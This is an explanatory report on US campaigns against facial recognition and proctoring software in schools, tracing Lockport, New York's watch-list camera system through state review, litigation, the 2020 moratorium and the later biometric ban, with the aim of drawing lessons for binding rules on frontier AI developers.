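# Campaigns against surveillance technology in schools, and what they teach about binding AI rules

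## How schools buy surveillance technology, and who can forbid it

Since 2018, parents, students, teachers' unions and civil liberties groups in the United States have campaigned against facial recognition and proctoring software in schools and universities. Facial recognition software turns a face in an image into a numerical template and compares it with stored templates. Some school districts have connected it to their security cameras. Proctoring software monitors a student during a remote exam through the webcam, microphone or screen and flags suspected cheating. It spread quickly through universities when the Covid-19 pandemic moved exams online.

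The campaigns had very different results. New York State has forbidden schools to use facial recognition, while a Texas district has installed it at 32 entryways, according to *Mapping Facial Recognition in Schools*, published in November 2026 by the London campaign group Privacy International. Some universities restricted or dropped proctoring software after student petitions. Other campaigns only got a contract cancelled, and some failed entirely.

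Why did some campaigns against surveillance technology in schools end in a binding rule, meaning a rule that someone can enforce against the party that breaks it? And does the answer help with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models? Laws single out these companies by computing power, revenue or both. A school district is a small public buyer, usually with an elected board, while a frontier developer is a large private company that makes the product. But the school cases have run long enough to show which results lasted, and the laws on frontier developers are much younger.

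### How a watch-list camera system works

A watch list is the stored set of faces that a camera system looks for, such as people whom a district has barred from its grounds. The Lockport City School District's *January 2020 AEGIS Security System Update* (2020), a notice to parents in a small city in western New York, describes a list of level 2 and level 3 sex offenders, suspended staff, people under a court order to stay away, and anyone who appears, on credible information, to pose a threat. The district left students off the list because the state education department had asked it to.

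The software detects each face in the video image and converts it into a template, a set of numbers that should stay roughly the same when the light or the angle changes. It then compares that template with each one on the watch list and gives every pair a similarity score. If a score passes a threshold, the system sends staff an alert with the images, and they confirm or reject the match. In *Facial recognition in Lockport schools*, a local public radio report (Mackie, 2020), Lockport's technology director said that a face match needed two levels of human checking.

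Face recognition errors depend largely on the match threshold. Raising it produces fewer false matches but makes the system miss more of the people it is meant to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* illustrates this with a dispute over Amazon's Rekognition. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) compared photographs of members of Congress with mugshots at the default threshold of 80 percent, and the software matched 28 members to other people's mugshots. Amazon replied, correctly, that its documentation recommended 99 percent for uses like policing.

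Matching faces against a watch list also requires a stricter threshold than unlocking a phone. A phone compares the person holding it only with its owner, but a school camera compares each passer-by with everyone on the list, so a longer list creates more chances of a false match.

### Why a low error rate still means false alarms

NIST, the US standards agency that tests these products, explains in *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* how to estimate false alarms. If the watch list has N faces and a single comparison has a false-match rate of f, the chance that an innocent passer-by sets off an alarm is about N × f when f is small. The expected number of false alarms is that chance times the number of faces scanned.

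In a hypothetical district with invented numbers, 2,500 students and staff each pass a camera twice a day, which makes 5,000 scans. The watch list holds 100 faces, and the software wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 pairs of strangers. The chance of a false alarm per scan is then 100 × 1/100,000, or 1 in 1,000, so the district gets 5 false alarms a day, or 900 in a school year of 180 days. If a person on the list turns up once a month, staff will see about a hundred false alarms for each true one. The district's false alarm rate is at the limit that British police guidance suggests for most operations, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026).

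Error rates also differ between groups of people. *This Company Sold Schools Facial Recognition Tech It Knew Was Racist*, by McCormack and Coyle for the New York Civil Liberties Union, cites an audit in which Lockport's system misidentified Black men four times as often as white men. If 500 of the 2,500 people in the example are misidentified at four times the rate of the rest, the other 2,000 still account for 4,000 scans and 4 false alarms a day. The 500 account for 1,000 scans and, at 4 false alarms per 1,000 scans, also set off 4. The daily total rises from 5 to 8, and a fifth of the people set off half of the alarms. Someone in the larger group can expect one false alarm in about three years, and someone in the smaller group about three in two years.

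Estimates of such gaps fall both above and below fourfold. The Federation of American Scientists reports that in NIST's tests, the ten best systems produced on average about 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. The chief scientist of one leading company estimated that the gap between racial groups in practice is about 1.5-fold.

Lockport's technology director expected staff to catch false matches easily, and there is fair evidence that people catch most of them. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested 801 untrained volunteers on pairs of faces that commercial software had wrongly matched. The volunteers caught more than 90 percent of the errors at the software's loosest setting and about 80 percent at the strictest, because a strict threshold lets through only the closest look-alikes. At 80 percent,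 the district with 5 false alarms a day would still have one. School staff would probably catch fewer, because the volunteers saw clear, passport-style photographs and had not been told that the software had declared a match. The volunteers also rejected about a third of the genuine matches. A second reviewer helps less than one might hope, since look-alikes that fooled the first will often fool the second.

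Some systems do far better than the example. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 10 false alerts from more than three million faces scanned in London over a year. At that rate the illustrative district would have about three a year. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten alerts involved Black people, though the police called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Longer lists can produce more false alerts. The National Physical Laboratory's figures for the Corsight software are 1 false alert in 57,000 scans with 1,800 faces on the list, and 1 in 5,700 with 18,000. NIST notes that some products hold the rate steady as the list grows. A school board can therefore learn very little from a vendor's accuracy figure unless it also knows the threshold,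 the length of the list, the quality of the cameras and the number of people who walk past them.

### How proctoring software works

A remote exam with proctoring software usually starts with an identity check, in which the student holds a photo ID up to the webcam. Balash, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Examiners*, read the privacy policies of 25 proctoring services. All 25 disclosed using the webcam, all but one asked for photo ID, and many recorded the microphone or the screen. Some exams also require a room scan, where the student pans the camera to show that no one else is there and no notes are lying about. The software may then block other web pages until the exam ends.

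*Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types of proctoring. In live proctoring, a person watches the exam as it happens. In recorded proctoring, someone reviews the video and logs later. In automated proctoring, software flags suspicious events for a person to review. Automated systems can follow eye movements, detect faces and objects, and pick up sounds.

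A flag marks unusual behaviour, not necessarily cheating. Ordinary causes include fidgeting, repetitive self-calming movements, a trip to the toilet and noise from a small child nearby, according to Kwapisz and colleagues, who interviewed sixteen students with disability accommodations. They cite one student whom a service ejected from a test for using a zoom function. Students made similar objections in petitions that Zhang gathered in 2020 for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In one petition, students at Miami University in Ohio complained that the software treated looking away from the screen as suspicious and had trouble detecting darker skin.

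Human review of flagged sessions therefore matters a great deal, but for some years most flagged sessions were not reviewed. Meazure Learning's *ProctorU to Discontinue Exam Integrity Services That Rely Exclusively on AI* reports that schools or testing authorities reviewed only about 11 percent of them, based on data from ProctorU, a popular vendor. An audit at the University of Iowa found 14 percent. ProctorU gave up software-only proctoring in May 2021 because, eCampus News (2021) reported, the company believed humans are best able to judge whether behaviour is suspicious. But participants in a workshop on computing exams, written up in *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), observed that recorded sessions with AI flags had added to the work of reviewing.

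### Who decides

In most American school districts, the school board approves large purchases. The board in Magnolia, Arkansas, approved $287,217 for more than 200 cameras with facial recognition at two schools, according to the trade news site Biometric Update. Boards may not vote on smaller purchases beforehand. In Upper Moreland, Pennsylvania, the board lets its finance chief sign contracts below the state's bidding threshold and report on them afterwards, according to Education Week's *More Than Calculators and Red Tape* (2019). A state audit of Lockport criticized the lack of transparency and competition in a $3.3 million contract for recognition software, Biometric Update also reported.

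Outside money makes it easier for schools to buy surveillance technology. A guide from the Security Industry Association (2021), a trade body, lists federal school-safety grants of up to $500,000 that districts could spend on video surveillance, with a local match of 25 percent. Privacy International found that families often hear of a system only once it is running. By then, campaigners have to undo a purchase, which is harder than stopping one.

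The superintendent, the district's chief executive, runs the system day to day. In Lockport the superintendent also decided when to remove a face from the watch list. The state education department oversees the district and can attach conditions to a system or halt it. New York's department stopped a trial run in Lockport over student data in June 2019 (Klein, 2019, *New York State Halts District's Plans To Install Facial-Recognition Software*). The state legislature can forbid the technology statewide. Courts can overrule any of these bodies, but only when someone with a legal claim brings a case.

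Often several of these bodies could act at the same time, and each can wait for another to do so. In 2020 two New York legislators sponsoring a moratorium pointed out in a joint statement, which Mackie quotes, that the education department and the districts already had the authority to impose one.

Decisions about online proctoring involve fewer people. The university buys the software, and often a single instructor chooses whether to use it. Students in the survey by Balash and colleagues reported that their instructor or institution had required proctoring for 97 percent of their proctored exams. *Educators' Perspectives of Using (or Not Using) Online Exam Proctoring* (2023) found that 14 of 26 educators who had used such tools were not at all concerned about students installing the software, perhaps because the educators did not have to install it on their own home computers. A university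 can also take the choice away from instructors. Zhang reports that after a petition with 27,000 signatures, the City University of New York decided that faculty may not compel students to take part in online proctoring.

### What a campaign can win

The possible results differ in whom they bind and in how easily someone can undo them. From weakest to strongest:

| Outcome | Whom it binds | What ends it |
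|---|---|---|
| Cancelled contract | Nobody, once the contract is over | The next purchase |
| District policy | The district's own staff | A vote of the same board |
| Court order for one person | The school, in its treatment of that person | A higher court, or a change in the facts or the law |
| Moratorium | Every school that the law covers | A date or a stated condition |
| Ban | Every school that the law covers | Repeal or amendment |

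Cancelling a contract can be a victory for the students concerned, but it creates no rule. A district policy does, although it may regulate only how the board decides. The ACLU's *Model School Board Policy for the Consideration of Student Surveillance Technologies* (2023) applies whenever a district considers such a purchase, and it first requires the district to define the precise problem it wants to solve. How a court order compares with a policy is debatable. The order covers one person while a policy covers thousands, but a judge can punish a school that disobeys the order, whereas a board that ignores its own policy may answer only to voters.

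A moratorium is a prohibition that lasts until a date or until a stated condition is met, while a ban has no end date. A moratorium's strength depends on its condition. New York's ran until July 1, 2022 or until the education commissioner gave authorization, whichever came later, according to an order of the New York State Education Department (2023), so the date alone could not end it. How the law defines the technology matters as much. New York's law covered biometric technology, meaning tools that identify people by bodily traits. A memo from the New York State Education Department lists fingerprints, voice and gait alongside the face, so a district could not get around the law by switching from one trait to another.

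The effect of such a law depends largely on four legal mechanisms. A sunset clause ends the law on a set date unless the legislature acts, so campaigners have to win again to keep it. A grandfather clause exempts contracts or systems already in place, which rewards districts that bought early. A private right of action lets the people affected sue; without one, enforcement depends on whether an agency or attorney general has the time and the will. Preemption means that a higher government's law overrides a lower government's rule. It can help a campaign when a state prohibition overrides a school board that wants cameras, and it can hurt one when a permissive state law cancels a stricter local rule or a permissive federal law cancels a stricter state one.

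## Lockport, New York: from a district purchase to a state moratorium

Lockport is a city of about 20,000 people near Niagara Falls. Its eight public schools had a little over 4,400 students in 2019, and in January 2020 the school district began using 300 cameras to compare their faces with a watch list. Opponents lost almost every local fight over the system, but then won a state law that required the district to turn it off and barred every other school in New York from buying one.

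### How the district came to buy the system

After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012, the district's insurance broker introduced it to Tony Olivo, a security consultant whose firm assessed the risks in each school building for free, according to the district's own timeline, *Smart Schools Project*. Mackie reported that Olivo later told the school board he had seen a Canadian company, SN Technologies, present its software at an anti-terrorism conference in Toronto and had asked whether it had a version for schools. He then helped the company adapt the product, called AEGIS, which looks for faces on a watch list and for drawn guns. In July 2015 his firm and the company tested it at Lockport High School with various guns, in consultation with the local police.

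The money for Lockport's purchase came from the state's Smart Schools Bond Act, which New York voters approved in 2014 and which set aside $2 billion for school technology. Many districts spent their share on laptops and better internet connections, but the act also allowed "high-tech security". According to Coyle and Richardson's *Bottom-Up Biometric Regulation* (2023), a district had to notify parents, students and teachers, hold a public hearing, apply to a state review board and then claim its costs back. Coyle was the civil liberties lawyer who led the later lawsuit, so their account is a campaigner's, though it is heavily documented.

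Lockport held its hearing on the afternoon of Wednesday, August 17, 2016, during the summer holidays. According to the minutes, no member of the public spoke. The district applied in September and certified that it had consulted everyone it was required to, but the president of the local teachers' union said nobody had consulted teachers. The review board (the state education commissioner, the budget director and the chancellor of the state university, or their delegates) approved the plan in November 2017.

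The district had not waited for that approval. In June 2017 it ordered one year of AEGIS through Olivo's firm. In February 2018 the school board required bidders for the rest of the work to use the AEGIS software. The board had already settled on the product when the first resident objected in print later that month.

### What the different prices count

Accounts of the cost run from $1.4 million to more than $4 million because they count different things.

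| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $95,750 | One year of AEGIS, ordered from Olivo's firm in 2017 while the district waited for state money |
| $1.4 million | The five-year licence for the AEGIS software |
| $2.7 million | The AEGIS system and the new surveillance cameras |
| $3.8 million | The whole security part of the 2016 application, including wiring and servers |
| $4.3 million | Lockport's entire allocation under the bond act |

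The district's timeline also lists the largest sum as the total cost of the facial recognition system, although the same page lists $200,000 of it for school internet connections.

Olivo's share of the money also became a grievance. Jim Shultz, the parent who led the opposition, wrote in *Spying on Children Won't Keep Them Safe* (The New York Times, 2019) that a proposed licensing agreement would have paid Olivo's firm $95,450 a year for five years, or about $477,000. He added that neither Olivo nor the district would disclose the final payment. Olivo told Mackie that he had earned no commission on the sale and that SN Technologies paid him as a consultant. He still had a conflict of interest, because he had assessed the schools' weaknesses, recommended the remedy and, by his own account, taken money from its maker.

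### The campaign inside the city

Shultz wrote a regular column for the local daily, the Lockport Union-Sun & Journal. After the paper mentioned the software in a report on a February 2018 board meeting, he questioned the plan in his column and started a petition asking the district to pause the project and hold a new public hearing. More than a hundred residents signed. The paper's editorial board backed a postponement on March 28, the same day the school board awarded the installation contract to a local company, Ferguson Electric.

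Shultz next urged residents to vote down the whole school budget until the district gave way. That failed too, and it was a clumsy tactic because a parent who disliked the cameras had to vote against everything else in the budget. He also sought support on the town's Facebook page, where residents complained about wasted money and "big brother". Coyle and Richardson credit the posts with enlisting local support, but the posts led to no official decision. In a city of 20,000, a hundred signatures and some angry posts gave board members little reason to fear losing their seats.

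The complaints were partly about money and partly about what the system could do. Shultz told Buffalo Toronto Public Media (2018) that anyone with access to the recordings could map which students spent time together. The district promised never to use the system that way. But the district's timeline lists, among the AEGIS products, a search engine for finding specific people in recorded video, so the worry was plausible. The cameras covered hallways, stairwells, cafeterias and playgrounds, and the district kept the footage for 60 days or longer.

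The local paper did more than the petition to draw attention to the dispute outside Lockport. Its reporter Connor Hoffman went to every school board meeting and repeatedly requested records from the district and the state. Coyle and Richardson trace the national coverage, including Shultz's opinion piece and a news feature in the New York Times, to his reporting. The opinion piece made the case known far beyond western New York, but it had no recorded effect on the school board. It cannot have started the legislation, because it appeared on June 7, 2019, two days after a committee of the state legislature approved a bill on the subject.

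### What the records request turned up

Shultz also asked the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU), the ACLU's state affiliate, for help. On June 18, 2018, the NYCLU urged the state education department to review its approval of Lockport's money, and it asked the district for documents under the state's freedom of information law. The district sent hundreds of documents and emails.

In *We asked for answers on facial recognition in schools. Our questions remain*, Coyle reports finding evidence of only one public meeting before the application and no emails or flyers to families. Olivo's firm appeared to hold the software licence and to have received part of the fee paid to Ferguson. In an email, one school official had raised the idea of using the system to enforce the code of conduct. Coyle also found no policy on who could see the data, no rules for adding people to the watch list, no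 instructions for staff on handling a false match, and no research on whether such systems work. The district had planned to switch the cameras on that September.

The district had also mistakenly sent the NYCLU private student files and passwords for district email accounts. The NYCLU therefore did not publish the full set of records, and pointed out that a district this careless with its own passwords was about to store children's biometric data.

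The board had already made the purchase by the time of the request, but the request turned a general complaint about spending into a list of specific gaps that a regulator could order the district to fill. The education department first intervened in the same month as the NYCLU's letter, and Shultz credited the NYCLU for that.

### The state department delays the system, then clears it

The department could act because section 2-d of the state's Education Law protects "student data" and lets the department's chief privacy officer order a district to assess privacy risks. Most of the detail about the next 18 months comes from NYCLU's *Verified Petition* (2020), which opened the later lawsuit. The petition gives the opponents' side, but it quotes the department's letters at length.

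In June 2018 the department asked Lockport to wait until it had carried out a privacy assessment. That November, the district's first draft policy put suspended students on the watch list. In December the department rejected the assessment, partly because its author had not understood that images of students on the district's servers were personal information. In April 2019 the district hired an outside company to monitor the cameras, then cancelled the contract after the department objected. The department halted a planned test in June and told the district to wait again in September.

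In August 2019 the school board removed suspended students from the list of people the system would look for. In September the district wrote to the department that the system would not create or keep any student data, and that it did not believe it needed further approval. On November 27 the chief privacy officer replied that, with a few more changes to the policy, the department's concerns "appear to be addressed". Lockport turned on the system on January 2, 2020. The plaintiffs allege that it did so without making all of those changes.

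Pressure on the department therefore led to a delay of about 16 months and kept students off the watch list. It could not achieve more because the department was enforcing a law about student data and had no rule about cameras. Once the district declared that it held no such data, the department dropped its objection. The department also had its earlier approval to defend, since the education commissioner sits on the board that granted the money.

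The legal dispute was over whether the system collected student data. The NYCLU argued that the software collects biometric data from every student because it has to measure each face to check it against the list. *New York lawmakers vote to pause facial recognition in schools* (Thompson, 2020) reports that the superintendent, Michelle Bradley, said the system stored nothing until it made a match and staff confirmed it. But in January 2020 she wrote to a state legislator that the system did retain data after an alert. A false match on a student would then leave a record of that student, so it was hard to maintain that the system kept no student data.

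### The safety case

The district bought the system to prevent shootings, and its officials never stopped defending it on those grounds. The technology director told Mackie that the system alerted the police automatically when staff confirmed a gun, and that the minutes or seconds gained could save lives. Bradley called it an additional layer of security that students, staff and visitors should not have to do without.

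The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a nonprofit that works on privacy and technology, told Mackie there was no evidence that such systems make schools safer. Most school shooters are current students, but Lockport had satisfied the education department by agreeing to leave students off its list. The system could still identify barred adults and detect guns, though not guns inside a bag.

The gun detector also made errors. Emails that Vice obtained through records requests show that in early 2020 SN Technologies was training it to recognize broom handles, which it had been mistaking for guns. A month later it was still sending false gun alerts. These errors were riskier than false face matches because a gun alert needed only one human check and alerted the police automatically, while a face match needed two checks and did not alert them automatically. Shultz said the police had promised to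 treat any gun alert as a live shooting. Neither the district nor the police would tell Vice whether a false alert had ever brought officers to a school.

The company's chief executive, KC Flynn, replied that construction at the high school had disturbed the cameras and their connections. He said the system had worked fully once the company finished its adjustments and that, according to the district, the gun-detection tool was meeting expectations.

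### The audit

In August 2019, while the department was still reviewing the system, SN Technologies told the district that the software misidentified Black men twice as often as white men and Black women ten times as often. The accounting firm Freed Maxick checked those figures and reported in October that the correct ones were four times and sixteen times.

The auditors compared the company's summary with NIST's published results for an algorithm by the French firm id3, which SN Technologies said it licensed. They did not test the cameras in Lockport, and the audit did not cover accuracy on children. The link to id3 is also doubtful. Patrick Grother, the scientist who ran NIST's tests, told Vice that NIST had never tested an id3 algorithm that fitted the company's description, and that he had warned a lawyer for the district about this in 2019.

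The gap also varies between rounds of testing. Mackie reported a later NIST test in which the id3 algorithm wrongly matched about 1 in 10,000 white men, 1 in 3,000 Black men and 1 in 1,000 Black women. Compared with white men, the rate was about three times as high for Black men and ten times as high for Black women, which is closer to the vendor's figures than to the auditors'. The exact multiple matters less than the district's initial reliance on the seller's number and its decision to go ahead after both the auditors and a federal scientist had disputed it.

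Flynn "categorically" denied that his company had lied to or misled the district. He said that the software was more than 99.9 percent accurate regardless of race or gender, that the audit had verified this, and that the company had paid for the audit but had not taken part in it. Software that accurate can still have a wide racial gap in its error rates. If it wrongly matched 1 white man in 20,000 and wrongly matched Black women 16 times as often, it would be right 99.995 percent of the time for white men and 99.92 percent for Black women, both above 99.9 percent.

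The audit became public through a records request. Early in 2020 Bradley asked Monica Wallace, the state Assembly member behind a bill to halt the technology, to exempt Lockport, and sent her documents in defence of the system. The Union-Sun & Journal then requested and obtained those documents. The NYCLU used the audit in its lawsuit that June, and Vice reported on it in December, after both houses of the legislature had passed the bill. The audit may have helped persuade the governor to sign the bill, but it was not why the legislature passed it.

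### The system in use, and the lawsuit

Opposition grew once the cameras were running. In February 2020 the NYCLU held a town hall in the public library, and between 40 and 50 people came. For many of them it was the first chance to discuss the system together in person, three and a half years after the hearing that nobody attended. In June Renee Cheatham, a parent and opponent of the system, won a seat on the school board, though this did not give opponents a majority. Turnout was four times the five-year average, but the pandemic had also changed how people voted that year.

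On June 22, 2020, Shultz and Cheatham, represented by the NYCLU, sued the state education department. The district, which they had not sued, later joined the case to defend its system. They asked the court to annul the department's November 2019 letter and order the cameras turned off, arguing that the department had reversed its position even though the facts had not changed. In *Shultz v New York State Educ. Dept* (2021), the judge in Supreme Court, Albany County, dismissed the case as moot after the legislature had acted, so he never decided whether the system collected student data.

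The suit's main use was political. A day after the filing, it prompted a joint statement in which Wallace and her Senate counterpart, Brian Kavanagh, pressed the department and the district to adopt moratoriums themselves. *State Lawmakers to Lockport School District* (Hoffman, 2020) reports their argument that it made no sense to spend scarce money defending a technology the state might soon prohibit. Neither the department nor the district adopted a moratorium. Both houses passed the bill a month later, but the Assembly had already approved it a year before the suit, so the suit can at most have sped up the Senate's approval.

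### The bill

Wallace, who did not represent Lockport, took up the issue because the superintendent in Depew, a school district in her constituency, wanted the same system. Depew later bought a one-year subscription. Wallace introduced her bill in March 2019 after talking to the campaigners, and the NYCLU supplied arguments to her colleagues. The NYCLU pointed out in its *2019–2020 Legislative Memorandum* that the bill would make the education commissioner answer the questions that districts should have answered before buying.

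The first version of the bill, printed in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6787D* (2019), covered technology that used "a student's biometric record". An amendment in May 2019 changed this to tools that identify any individual. The change mattered because under the first wording Lockport could have argued, as it did to the education department, that its system used no student data and so fell outside the law.

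The Assembly passed the bill by 128 votes to 19 on June 20, 2019, the last day of the session. The Senate did not take it up. Kavanagh said that his chamber had run out of time, according to Roy (2019), in *Albany Starting to Grapple with Facial Recognition Technology*. If the Senate had passed the bill that summer, a law might have been in force before Lockport switched the cameras on. Instead, the campaign had another year to gather support. The New York City teachers' union backed the bill, and more than 100 state and national organizations signed a memo supporting it, according to the ACLU's *NYCLU Sues New York State Education Department over Approval of Facial Recognition*. The sponsors also extended the proposed moratorium to July 2022 or later.

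In June 2019 the FPF recommended a narrow moratorium on facial recognition for security in public schools and warned that a broad ban could affect other security programmes. The legislature kept the broad version, which covered all biometric technology and included private schools. The Assembly passed it again on July 21, 2020, and the Senate followed the next day by 46 votes to 14, according to LegiScan's record of the bill, *NY A06787* (2019).

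### Why the legislature acted when the others had not

The school board and the education department each had a decision to defend. The board had chosen the product, vouched for the consultation and spent the money. By November 2019 the state had reimbursed nearly $2.9 million, so giving up the system would probably have freed little money for anything else. Board members who dropped it would have had to admit a mistake and answer for any attack that followed. Legislators had not bought the system, so they could vote for a pause without declaring that Lockport's officials had been wrong.

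Legislators also faced an easier question. The district had to decide whether its cameras made children safer, and the department had to decide whether a policy complied with a privacy law. Wallace asked her colleagues who should decide. In an interview for Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *NYS Senate to vote on biometric technology in schools, including facial recognition* (2020), she said the choice was between the local superintendent and the state, and that the state should at least set minimum rules first. A legislator who had no view on facial recognition could agree with that. Wallace told Roy that most of her colleagues had not known schools were buying the technology, and that once they knew, nearly all wanted a study.

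The state campaign also had a larger audience. In Lockport, opponents had to persuade a volunteer board in a city where few people had complained. Statewide, each news report reached parents whose schools did not yet have the cameras and who did not want them, and Wallace said that emails from parents increased as the coverage grew. Other districts' plans made the threat real to them. The department was a poor safeguard. In spring 2020 it quietly removed facial recognition from the security systems that bond money could pay for, but the state was still approving applications that included it as late as July 30, eight days after the Senate vote. The NYCLU counted at least 11 districts that received approval, according to Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Cuomo signs temporary ban on use of facial recognition in schools* (2020).

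The timing probably helped too. Schools had been closed since mid-March, so voting to switch off the cameras took nothing away from students that summer. Cities across the country were also restricting police use of facial recognition. It is unclear whether the bill would have passed the Senate as easily in an ordinary year, but the lopsided Assembly vote in 2019, before the pandemic and the lawsuit, suggests that support was already broad.

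The sponsors refused the exemption Bradley had asked for. Kavanagh told Hoffman that the same standards should apply in every district, including Lockport (*State Senate to Vote on Facial Recognition Moratorium Bill*, 2020). An exemption would have spared the only school system in the state known to be using the technology.

The bill did not reach Governor Andrew Cuomo's desk until December 11. He signed it on December 22, 2020, saying that facial recognition might bring many benefits but raised "serious and legitimate privacy concerns", according to the New York State Senate's *Governor Cuomo Signs Legislation Suspending Use and Directing Study of Facial Recognition* (2020). The cameras had operated during normal school days for only about ten weeks, and Shultz told Vice that masks had since made the software useless. *New York Banned Facial Recognition in Schools. Will Other States Follow?*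 (Lieberman, 2020) reported that Bradley was "profoundly disappointed" and said the district would comply with the law.

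## New York after the moratorium: new purchases, a state report and a partial ban

Lockport turned off its facial recognition system when the moratorium took effect on December 22, 2020. Other districts kept buying camera software with similar features, and the state took until September 2023 to decide which biometric tools schools could use. The moratorium stayed in force until then because of how the legislature had worded it.

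### What section 106-b forbids

Early in 2021 the legislature corrected a technical error in the new law and moved it from the Education Law to section 106-b of the State Technology Law. The New York State Senate's *Use of biometric identifying technology in schools* gives the text, which defines biometric information as any measurable physical, physiological or behavioural characteristic attributable to a person. The forbidden technology is any tool with an automated or semi-automated process that "assists in verifying a person's identity" from such information. Because the definition includes semi-automated tools that only assist, a district cannot easily argue that its system is exempt because staff confirm each match, as they did in Lockport.

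Schools may not buy or use such a tool "for any purpose, including school security". The rule covers public, charter and private schools but not universities, and it does not exempt systems already in use. In *Regarding Chapter 2 of the Laws of 2021*, Akinyemi (2021), the chief privacy officer who had cleared Lockport's system in November 2019, told every school using biometric technology to stop at once unless an exception applied.

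The law has two exceptions. Schools may fingerprint prospective employees where education law calls for it, and they may identify employees who have consented in writing or whose union has consented in writing. The first exception came from Governor Cuomo, according to the Security Industry Association's *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023). Neither exception covers students, even with a parent's consent, so a school that let children pay for lunch with a fingerprint had to stop.

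Section 106-b sets no penalty, creates no private right of action and does not require any agency to inspect schools. A parent who suspects a violation can complain to the education department or look for another legal ground to sue, as the Lockport families did when they challenged the department's letter.

### Why delay keeps the prohibition in force

The prohibition lasts until July 1, 2022 or until the education commissioner authorizes the technology, "whichever occurs later". The commissioner cannot authorize it until the state's Office of Information Technology Services has published a report on twelve topics, including false matches, effectiveness, data retention and cost. The office must first hold public hearings and seek the views of teachers, parents and experts on security and civil rights. This section of the law sets no deadline for the report and does not require the commissioner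 to make a decision after it is published, so the prohibition continues if either the office or the commissioner does nothing.

The report came out on August 7, 2023, more than 13 months after the date in the law. If the legislature had written "whichever occurs first", schools could have gone back to facial recognition in July 2022, when the state had barely begun its study.

The wording also gave the industry a reason to complain about delay. Early in 2023 Jake Parker, who lobbies for the Security Industry Association, told New York Focus, a news site that covers state politics, that he had heard nothing from the education department since October. Officials had not answered his latest message. If the law had set a fixed expiry date, as Colorado's moratorium did, opponents of the technology would have been pressing officials to act in time.

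### The lawsuit ends without a ruling on student data

The same wording ended the Lockport families' case. The families had continued it after the moratorium because the department had never withdrawn its 2019 letter. In the NYCLU's *After Moratorium on Biometric Tech in Schools, Families Seek Revocation*, their lawyer, Coyle, called the letter a dangerous precedent. On August 27, 2021, the judge in Supreme Court, Albany County, held that the families had already received all the relief they sought. Lockport could use the system again only if the commissioner authorized it under new rules, so the letter no longer had any legal effect.

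The families replied that the letter did not protect the data the cameras had collected during 2020. The judge answered that they had not asked for an order about stored data. He added that the letter did not exempt such data from section 2-d, the student privacy law, so the families could presumably still rely on that law if the data leaked.

New York courts may decide a moot case if the issue is likely to recur, typically escapes review, and is important and new. The judge found that the families had shown neither of the first two. Even if the issue was new, he wrote, it was "neither necessary nor prudent" to rule on it while a state report and the commissioner's decision were pending.

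He therefore did not decide whether a scan of a student's face produces personally identifiable information "from student records", which section 2-d protects. The NYCLU argued that it does, and the district denied it. A ruling for the families could have extended the privacy law to any camera software that measures students' faces, whatever it was called, but the campaign lost the chance of one because it won in the legislature.

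In its paperwork, the New York State Education Department still assumes, much as the district did, that a school can run facial recognition without handling student data. Its *Statement of Assurances* (2024), which superintendents sign to receive bond money, mentions privacy assessments for high-risk purchases "such as facial recognition", then adds that no such system will create or maintain student data or images.

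### New purchases during the moratorium

The Smart Schools Review Board, the three-member state body that had approved Lockport's money, kept approving security cameras. Miguel and Schwarz, in *NY is Ignoring the Ban on Facial Recognition in Schools*, an NYCLU commentary from mid-2022, counted at least sixteen approvals in two years for plans that included products from Avigilon, a camera company owned by Motorola Solutions. Two more districts had won approval for systems from a rival, Verkada. The moratorium law was then about 18 months old, so a few of the sixteen approvals may predate it.

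The Verkada districts were Locust Valley, on Long Island, and Thousand Islands, near the Canadian border. According to Biometric Update's *New York school districts plan facial recognition security despite ban*, Locust Valley assigned nearly all of its $386,964 in bond money to "high-tech security features", and Thousand Islands assigned a little over $330,000.

The sixteen plans show that the state paid for software with facial recognition, or something close to it, but not how many schools switched it on. Avigilon sells a general camera management program, and some versions include facial recognition. When introducing the feature, Avigilon (2019) gave the example of a high school whose security team receives an alert when a banned person enters the campus. But customers had to license their cameras for the feature and build a watch list before it would work.

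### How "appearance search" blurred the definition

The closest substitute was Avigilon's Appearance Search, which searches recordings, whereas a watch-list system scans live video. Staff describe a person, or in some cases upload a picture, and the software finds other footage of that person. Recode, a technology news site, reported that the search uses age, gender, clothing and facial characteristics, and found the feature or similar tools in at least nine American school districts. In material quoted by Miguel and Schwarz, Avigilon says the search can follow someone who has changed clothes because it draws on "the unique characteristics of a person's face".

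The company maintains that this is not full facial recognition. It has a point, because the software does not name the person it finds. The statute refers to "verifying a person's identity", and a search that returns every clip of a boy in a red jacket does not establish who he is. But a school employee who uploads a photograph of a known student already has the name, and the search then shows where that student went all day. The software is at least helping to identify someone by their face, which is all the statute's definition seems to require. Sean Patton of IPVM, a firm that researches security cameras, told New York Focus that Avigilon's software "absolutely can and does use biometric analytics" in some functions.

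Verkada also denied that its tools were facial recognition, though Miguel and Schwarz point to a sales video on school safety advertising "face search". They consider both companies' denials misleading and think New York's definition is broad enough to cover the products either way. In a letter to customers reported by New York Focus, Avigilon's parent was more cautious than in its marketing, warning that the technology could violate state and local biometrics laws because it can generate "appearance signatures". Avigilon's product documentation, in *Geographic areas for Alta Video Face and Gender search*, makes the customer responsible for complying with the law. In New York that customer is a school district, which may have less legal expertise than the vendor.

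Verkada's behaviour elsewhere suggests why the companies did not disable the features for New York schools. By early 2023 it had switched off face detection and its alerts for "persons of interest" in Texas, Illinois, Baltimore and Portland, Oregon, according to Biometric Update's *Face biometrics dropped by Verkada in 4 US locales* (2023). Each of those places limits how private parties may use facial recognition. New York's section 106-b binds only schools, so a vendor does not violate it by leaving the features on. Verkada may have had other reasons, but the pattern fits a company that responds more to its own legal risk than to its customers'.

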